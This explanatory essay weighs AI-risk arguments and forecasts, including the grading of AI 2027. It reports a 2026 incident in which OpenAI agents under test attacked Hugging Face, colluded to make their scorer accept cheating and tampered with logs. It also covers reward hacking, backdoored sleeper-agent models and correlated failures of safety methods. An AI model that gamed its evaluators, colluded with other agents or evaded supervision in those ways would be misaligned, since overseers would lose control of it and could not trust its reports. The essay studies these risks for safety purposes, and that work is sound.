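| Capability | People will turn AI tools into agents | Tallinn, 2011 | Useful AI can remain a tool | Right |
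| Capability | The best score on a software benchmark will reach 85% by mid-2025 | AI 2027, 2025 | Progress will be slower | Wrong: 74.5% |
| Capability | The leading AI company's annualised revenue will reach $18 billion in 2025 | AI 2027, 2025 | AI companies will earn much less | Right: about $20 billion |
| Misalignment | Systems will exploit flaws in their rewards | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | None, since engineers already knew this | Right, but not a new prediction |
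| Misalignment | Systems will resist correction | Bostrom, 2014 | Systems will have no reason to mind | Unclear: models sometimes keep working when told to stop, but usually under conflicting instructions |
| Misalignment | Machines will struggle to understand what people want | Attributed to early work on friendly AI | Machines can learn this from people | Mostly wrong about understanding, open about motivation |
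| Misalignment | In 2025, ordinary use will produce no incident as extreme as those of 2023–24 | AI 2027, 2025 | Such incidents will continue | Doubtful, because of "MechaHitler" |

A reader of the Mechanize essay traced reward hacking, which proponents sometimes receive credit for predicting, to a 1998 paper on teaching a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. The researchers rewarded the system for riding towards the target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In 2004, other researchers built a Lego robot that earned reward for staying on a track, and it learned to drive forwards and backwards along one straight section. Anyone who knew this work would have expected reward hacking, even without believing in a long-term danger.

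It is less clear whether anyone predicted that machines would struggle to understand people. Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly. Proponents reply that they were worried about motivation, and Bostrom did write in 2014 that a superintelligence might understand what its programmers meant but pursue something else. Still, many readers of the early work would probably have been surprised that models learned to interpret ordinary requests without anyone first writing down a theory of human values.

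### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains many more checkable predictions. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, defended this level of detail on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), while accepting that it made the scenario less likely to come true.

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already described in 2021 what he expected from AI up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander jokes that Kokotajlo got it all right, then lists some errors. For example, Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. Alexander works with Kokotajlo's group, so his praise is not independent.

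*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared actual progress on each quantity with the progress predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. One large miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

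The graders preferred to average across categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all fifteen gives a higher overall figure, 75%. The result for coding time horizons, which measure the length of programming task AI can complete, also depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace in one version but only 66% of the pace in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

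In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and uses about 75% as its working figure. The group had removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the new figure doesn't show that reality had been catching up with the scenario. The update also recorded two new misses: in the scenario, China's government had brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, and the public had become much more concerned about AI than one survey suggests.

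This is a respectable record, and the group published its failures. But it graded its own work, and its method has no clear threshold for failure. The graders ask whether events are roughly on track or heading in a different direction, then estimate the speed. If events had moved at only 30% of the predicted pace, they could still have called the scenario right but slow. Their next forecast is easier to check. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone in mid-2027, meaning that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

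Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. In a separate survey, they predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. But they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual combined revenue, so AI 2027's revenue prediction was both unusual and close to correct.

Even perfect capability forecasts would not settle the argument with Mechanize. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general AI may expect it to arrive later without expecting lower scores. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize.

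AI 2027 made far fewer gradable predictions about misalignment. It predicted that models in 2025 would flatter people and sometimes lie in contrived demonstrations, but that ordinary use would produce no incident as extreme as those of 2023–24, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. The "MechaHitler" episode may have shown that the last prediction was too optimistic, but the graders couldn't decide because users had prompted some of the behaviour. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The scenario's catastrophe depends on misalignment, so a grade of 65% or 75% for the pace of progress doesn't mean the catastrophe is that likely.

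### The Hugging Face attack

Several times in 2026, AI agents under test acted on outside systems without authorisation. In the best-documented case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August, after two of its staff and a Redwood Research contractor had spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, reports that the agents also worked together for several days on ways to make the scorer accept cheating. The evidence about motive is limited because OpenAI controlled the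 investigators' access, and noze adds that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

Such sustained cooperation is hard to explain as a random malfunction, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the agents had learned to pursue high test scores or had a lasting goal of their own. METR's finding fits score-seeking better. An agent with a hidden long-term goal might also want a high score, but it would have good reason to avoid an attack likely to attract attention. The *Brief independent investigation* also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

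The attack does support the idea of instrumental convergence. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. A system doesn't need an alien goal to behave this way. Mechanize's founders could accept that explanation, since they consider reward hacking one of the more plausible future risks.

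The title of that post is also informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote it, helped investigate the attack and has worked on AI risk for years. If she was surprised, the risk arguments had not led her to expect an attack like this so soon. The attack can reasonably make her more worried, but proponents can't claim to have specifically predicted it.

METR has since asked for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of METR's questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The answers could distinguish between the explanations better than the attack itself did. If agents stopped once cheating could no longer affect their score, that would favour score-seeking. If they kept trying to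 gain access or avoid supervision after the test was over, a lasting goal would become more likely.

### Has anyone observed what the argument requires?

Five days after the Mechanize essay, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made a different criticism in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He says the standard argument requires three phenomena: sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He found none of them by November 2025, sixty years after Good's paper, and concluded that people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

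If the absence of self-improving AI counts against the argument, then the argument does predict something before the catastrophe, which conflicts with part of the Mechanize charge. But for most of the sixty years no machine could do any useful AI research, so only the last few years really test the argument, and El Louadi's evidence is weaker than it sounds.

Two of El Louadi's graphs are also weak evidence. One shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a formula that assumes smooth improvement, so it could not have shown AI systems accelerating their own development. The other shows that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum.

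He also treats sycophancy as evidence against the risk argument, because a model that defers to people too much doesn't look like one that coldly pursues its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as evidence of alien drives, and Mechanize's founders call it human. Because all three rival views can easily explain sycophancy, observing it does little to show which is right.

AI has started to contribute more to its own development since El Louadi wrote. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in surveys of Anthropic's employees, estimates of how much AI speeds up coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The employees probably overestimate the speedup. Kokotajlo estimates 2 times, and a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks its result was too low. These figures support part of Good's prediction, but people still choose the research goals and pay for the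 computers, so this is not yet the self-sustaining process he described.

The Hugging Face attack is also some evidence of strategic awareness, since the agents worked out that they could influence their scorer and tried to tamper with logs. They pursued this for days within one test, which is far short of a strategy that lasts across tasks.

Nobody has observed misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to fix, and nobody would survive to report a case that killed everyone. But developers could observe a milder version, such as a harmful behaviour that they could not train out or that kept returning in stronger models. El Louadi says that the rate of catastrophic failures has instead fallen by orders of magnitude every year, though he cites no measurements. If researchers measured the rate for the same kinds of failure across successive models, a steady fall would count against the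 prediction that misalignment will become harder to fix as AI improves.

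## Can research on today's systems tell us about much stronger ones?

A steady fall in harmful behaviour from each model to the next would be reassuring about long-term risk only if the methods that produced it kept working in systems far more capable than today's. Some critics think it is too early to investigate whether they will, because nobody knows what those systems will look like.

### Is it too early to work on safety?

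In remarks to the BBC, repeated in NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity*, Yann LeCun said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Jets later became extremely reliable, and he expects the same of AI. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that Yudkowsky's warning is like supposing that engineers in 1960 would put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it.

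The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, so that year is a poor choice for LeCun's example. Still, Whittle could not have said much about safety, since engineers learned most of what made jets reliable by flying them. TIME added an editor's note that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could investigate each crash, but people who fear extinction from AI doubt that anyone would be left to investigate the worst AI failure.

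LeCun doesn't entirely follow his own advice. In the same interview he proposes building AI systems with hard-wired objectives, so that they cannot produce outputs that break their guardrails, and he compares writing the guardrails to writing laws. This is safety research on a design that nobody has finished, and if LeCun can usefully do it, other people can too.

*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* answers the objection with an example from nuclear physics. Detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed only a few years after physicists conceived of the chain reaction, so anyone who waited for a design would have had little time to prepare. The example shows that the warning can be short, but it is weaker evidence that early work on AI will succeed, because the physicists already had equations that applied to the eventual bomb.

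Robin Hanson made a fuller case for waiting in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). He notes that companies, cities and nations are more powerful than individuals, and in some ways smarter, yet none has destroyed the world. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep them in check, and outsiders seldom need to know how they work. The owners of an AI system would also have reasons to keep control of it. Hanson therefore thinks everyone else can mostly wait and deal with problems as they appear.

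His main exception is "foom", a sudden version of Good's intelligence explosion. In this scenario, one small team and its AI system keep finding improvements until, within hours or months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at innovating, or at stealing resources. Law and competition could no longer restrain it, so safety would depend on how the team had designed it at the start. Hanson thinks this is unlikely. He points out that someone can expect very intelligent machines and very fast progress without expecting one small team to outpace everyone else combined. The only other reason he sees for early work is a wish to keep all future generations under the present one's control, which he considers very hard and possibly not worth doing.

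In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why the size of the jumps matters. If human-level AI is 200 years away on average and depends on one discovery that could come in any year, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, which Hanson agrees is high enough to justify doing something. If it instead takes a hundred smaller discoveries in sequence, each needing two years on average, the expected wait is still 200 years, but the actual wait will probably be within about 20 years of that, and the chance of finishing next year is practically zero. Hanson thought innovation mostly came through many small discoveries. He put AI at least a century away, and compared building up a safety field so early to asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war.

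Hanson's argument about small steps depends on knowing roughly how many remain. Someone who has no idea whether the world has taken ten of the hundred steps or ninety-five can't be confident that the last one is far off. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* also disputes that foom is the main reason to start early. People may want to start now because they think the warning signs have already appeared, and Paul Christiano considers alignment work urgent although he doubts that foom is likely. Hanson asked the question again in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (June 2022) and complained that nobody in the debate had engaged with him for years.

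AI methods have been more continuous since 2017 than the case for waiting suggests. That year, researchers published both the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and the method of training systems on human preferences. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls training on human feedback a "default ingredient" of current systems. Someone who studied the weaknesses of this training method in 2017 was therefore studying an early form of the method used to train today's chatbots, and Christiano's bet on existing methods has held up for about ten years.

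Hanson was right that AI would advance through many improvements by many teams, and MIRI's record in theoretical research supports his doubts about working without a concrete design. But he thought useful work usually starts once there are concrete designs to study. There are now plenty, so his argument for waiting has become much weaker, even if foom never happens.

LeCun still thinks the important design is missing. In an interview with James Manyika of Google, he says language models lack a good model of how actions change the world and fail on questions too far from their training (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). He is working on systems that ignore unpredictable details and predict an abstract summary of a situation. For example, an AI that needs to predict where a car will go does not need to predict how every leaf along the road will move. If he is right, much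 of what researchers have learned about how language models work internally may not apply to these new systems. Lessons about flawed graders probably would still apply, provided developers train the new systems to score well on some measure.

### Does a safety method have to work on the first try?

Even if future systems descend directly from current ones, mistakes may become impossible to correct beyond some point. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

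Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't easily take over the world either. If people used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent than the last, they would have many chances to notice problems before anyone became powerful enough to defeat everybody else. They argue that AI will go through similar stages. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it.

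Yudkowsky and Soares answered a related point with a story about dragons. If people try to enslave unfriendly dragons, it hardly matters how slowly the dragons grow, because the adult dragons will still roast them. Barnett and his co-authors reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. This is a fair reply to the story, but their evidence from GPT-1 to GPT-5 has a similar limit, since all those models were on the "before" side of the gap.

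A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* argues that people can learn from failures with weaker systems, but that with much stronger ones "failure kills the observer". It adds that a method must work on both, even if progress from one to the other is gradual. The comment is right about that, but the size of the last step still matters. If a lift has carried 900 kilograms every day for a year, people have good reason to trust it with 1,000 kilograms but very little reason to trust it with 100 tonnes.

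Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, places the first critical try at the point, if there is one, when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. He notes that people can still learn from smaller failures before then, for example by catching a system trying to take over. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in conditions that are similar enough but less dangerous. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about AI is that nobody can rehearse this way, since a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to take over.

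The *non-review* also discusses an analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which people climb a ladder in the dark, each rung brings a larger reward, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. The reviewer replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold of this kind. But people on the lower rungs would have the same experience whether or not the top one was going to explode, so this is weak evidence against such a threshold. The analogy is also loaded, because it assumes nobody can examine the next rung before stepping on it.

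How quickly a system could cross the gap depends partly on how much physical power it could gain through intelligence alone. *AGI Ruin* describes a hypothetical system that orders biological materials online and persuades somebody to combine them, producing microscopic machines that build whatever it specifies. If that is possible, an AI system could become unstoppable without ever resembling a large company like Microsoft. If it isn't, the system would have to gain power through companies, armies or governments, which would take longer and give people more chances to notice. We could learn more about whether this is possible from experts in biology and manufacturing than from observing chatbots.

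A period of gradual change might reduce the danger without removing it. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* thought a takeover would be about three times less likely if people first had three years to work with nearly human-level systems. That would still leave a 30% chance, starting from MIRI's 90%. Similarly, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that a takeover is plausible but that Yudkowsky has not justified a probability above 98%.

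Developers could collect evidence on this dispute by taking a safety method that worked on one model, applying it unchanged to the next, stronger model, and recording the failures before fixing any of them. If methods usually kept working, and the failures were mild and easy to see, that would favour Mechanize. If methods failed in unexpected ways with each new generation, or if models behaved well only when they recognised a test, that would favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Developers would have to publish the failures as well as the repaired product, since both sides would expect a series of well-behaved products.

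Even if a frozen method worked for ten generations in a row, its chance of failure at each step could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that the eleventh step is like the first ten, which the two sides disagree about.

### Can anyone predict a system more intelligent than themselves?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that no amount of evidence would be enough. They argue that people can't make an AI system safe without first predicting whether it will do harm, and that this may be impossible for a system more intelligent than they are. Their argument has two premises:

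1. No intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the decision through.
2. If there were a fairly simple test for whether a very intelligent system would decide to do harm, the system could run the test on itself and know in advance.

The argument rules out only a test that would make people certain about an AI system. A test could still make them almost sure, as a parent can be, without thinking about it, that they will never decide to poison their children. A test that gave people this much confidence about an AI system would be extremely valuable.

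They are more careful about an earlier impossibility proof, according to which no single program can check every possible AI system for safety. They point out that no single program can check whether every possible program is a working calculator either, but engineers still make reliable calculators because they only need to check the systems they build.

Pessimists also extrapolate when they use the failures of current methods as evidence about much stronger systems. Cappelen and his co-authors did this in their argument about how humanity might survive. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* examined the failures they cited. In one, a model that had learned to evaluate mathematical expressions kept asking the user an unnecessary question first. The researchers who collected that example had designed many of their cases to show the problem, and said the cases gave little information about how common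 it was. About half the examples in another list were older than the training method Cappelen and his co-authors were criticising.

In a stronger version of their argument, Svarc suggests that if many different methods have failed, newer ones may fail too. That would at least be an argument about a trend, but making it properly would also require counting the methods that worked and checking whether the failures got worse as systems became more capable.

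### Could people stop at a checkpoint?

Some critics accept that a superintelligence may be impossible to control but expect people to stop before building one, or before giving it too much power. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct this argument from public statements in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Others have pointed out that an AI system would need people to supply its electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy.

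Together these statements give five checkpoints. People can decide whether to:

- build a superintelligent system at all
- give up control of the resources it needs
- automate the whole economy
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- switch it off if it becomes dangerous

Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints would be of little use once a superintelligence existed. It could earn or steal money, break into military networks, manipulate people, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it would require people to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and then to cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading AI company joined.

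Their objection to the later checkpoints is nearly true by definition, because they assume a system that greatly exceeds people at planning and persuasion. They also consider each checkpoint only before or after superintelligence arrives, which leaves out the stage that Mechanize's founders care about. At that stage, which could come years earlier, a government could decide not to connect a much weaker system to its weapons, or a company could decide not to let one run a factory without supervision.

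Their point about cooperation is stronger, because people who have an opportunity to stop may not take it. Someone might deploy an unsafe system because they believe it is safe or fear that a competitor will deploy one first. One participant in an exchange reproduced in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* leaves out this possibility, saying the worst that can happen is that people fail to make such systems safe and "we won't deploy them".

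The best evidence for the checkpoints argument would be cases in which a developer saw a warning sign it had named in advance and stopped even though stopping hurt it, and its competitors stopped too. A developer that paused and then lost its customers to a less careful rival would be evidence against the argument, as would one that reached its own limit and moved it. Experiments on models can help people define the warning signs, but they can't show whether a company or government will act on them.

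### Weak-to-strong generalisation

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody could run that experiment yet in 2023, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a small version of the problem. They used a weak AI model in place of the people and had it supervise a stronger one.

The researchers first trained a weak model on a task and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained a stronger model on those labels. If the stronger model only copied the weak one, it would make the same mistakes. But it might already have learned a good deal about the task in its earlier training, and use the labels mainly to work out what it was being trained to do. It could then do better than the weak model, a result called weak-to-strong generalisation.

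The team measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one made up:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak score) ÷ (ceiling − weak score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when researchers train it on correct labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%. The strong model has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap. A result of 0 would mean that it did no better than the weak model, and a result of 1 would mean that the weak model's mistakes did not lower its score.

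Strong models usually did better than their supervisors. In the best-known result, a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, and GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5. The team had added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers when they differed from the labels. The method's results varied by task, and it worked much less well for training a model to judge which chatbot answers people would prefer. This weakness matters because alignment depends heavily on judging what people want.

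Burns's team also tried supervising the strongest model through models of intermediate size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model scores 60%, that three stronger models have ceilings of 70%, 80% and 90%, and that each recovers half the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. If the weak model supervises the strongest one directly, the strongest one scores 75%. If the weak model supervises the least capable of the three, which supervises the second, which supervises the strongest, the three score 65%, 72.5% and about 81%. Under these assumptions, a gradual increase in capability makes supervision easier and a sudden jump makes it harder. This is the question Mechanize and Yudkowsky disagree about, in a form that people can measure.

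Dung and Mai mention a 2024 study by Shin and colleagues that helps explain why the method works. Some examples contain simple patterns that the weak model can also detect, and the strong model learns from those examples. This suggests that the method may work less well when the supervisor can understand little of the task.

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their experiment differs from the real problem. A strong model may find it easier to imitate human mistakes than a small model's mistakes, because it has read so much human writing. The strong models had also probably seen people do similar tasks in their training data, which may have given them an advantage they would not have on tasks no person can do.

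The measure depends on correct labels, which researchers need to calculate the ceiling. For work that no person can check, they would have none, so they could not tell whether a strong model had recovered 90% of the gap or 10%. The score also treats all mistakes alike. Two models that score 75% have recovered the same share of the gap, even if one finds some questions difficult and the other answers some falsely on purpose. But only the second might pick the questions where a false answer would matter most.

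### Do safety methods fail together?

Dung and Mai report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both endorsed defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without causing a disaster, though Google DeepMind did so specifically for misuse. In its 2025 plan for AGI safety, Google DeepMind explicitly assumes that general capabilities won't jump suddenly without a large increase in computing power or research effort, so developers can test and adjust their methods as they go. Stating this assumption openly lets people check it against each new generation of models. If it is wrong, the case for testing and adjusting is much weaker.

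Defence in depth also requires protections that do not all fail for the same reason. In Dung and Mai's example, ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together. Most real cases would be somewhere in between. If there is a 2% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, the total risk is at least 2%, and adding an eleventh method with the same weakness does not lower that minimum.

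Dung and Mai looked for such conditions by checking seven alignment methods against seven ways in which they might fail:

1. Developers are unwilling to accept the extra cost or lower performance.
2. Capabilities become extremely high or rise in sudden jumps.
3. Models become deceptive early in training.
4. AI systems collude with each other.
5. Narrow training makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, as the insecure code did.
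6. Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
7. Good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations.

| Method | What developers do | Failure modes out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Reward answers that people prefer | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Have an AI system judge answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a strong model with a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
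| Debate | Have two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Find and change the internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Build up a stronger assistant in stages, as Christiano proposed | 2 | 0 |

The three methods that are easiest to add to current training have nearly the same weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look better, but using them would leave developers with weaker or more expensive systems. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be more willing to accept this than companies afraid of falling behind.

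The seventh failure mode affects every method except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the two have largely different weaknesses. But both methods depend on good behaviour carrying over from training to new situations, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

The counts are only a rough guide because they give every failure mode the same weight, and a method with one likely failure could be worse than a method with five unlikely ones. The paper's text is also less favourable than its table in places. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that a big enough rise in capability could defeat Scientist AI. They expect representation engineering to work at any level of capability because it finds the parts of a network that drive a behaviour, but this assumes that researchers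 can still find those parts in a much more complicated system. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

There is some experimental evidence that safety methods can fail together. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in their input. They then tried to remove this flaw with human feedback, further training on good examples, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Dung and Mai report that even the three methods combined could fail. We can learn little about ordinary training from this or other experiments with planted flaws, but this one does show that counting the three methods as independent protections would have been a serious mistake.

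Developers would have to write these assumptions down in a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A company that wants to train a stronger model might argue that its methods made the current model behave well, that they will do the same for the next one, and that separate monitoring will catch the problem if they don't. The company can support the first claim with ordinary tests. For the second, it needs something like the record of frozen methods. For the third, it has to show that whatever made the training fail would not also make the monitoring fail. A reviewer could then reject the second or third claim without settling whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
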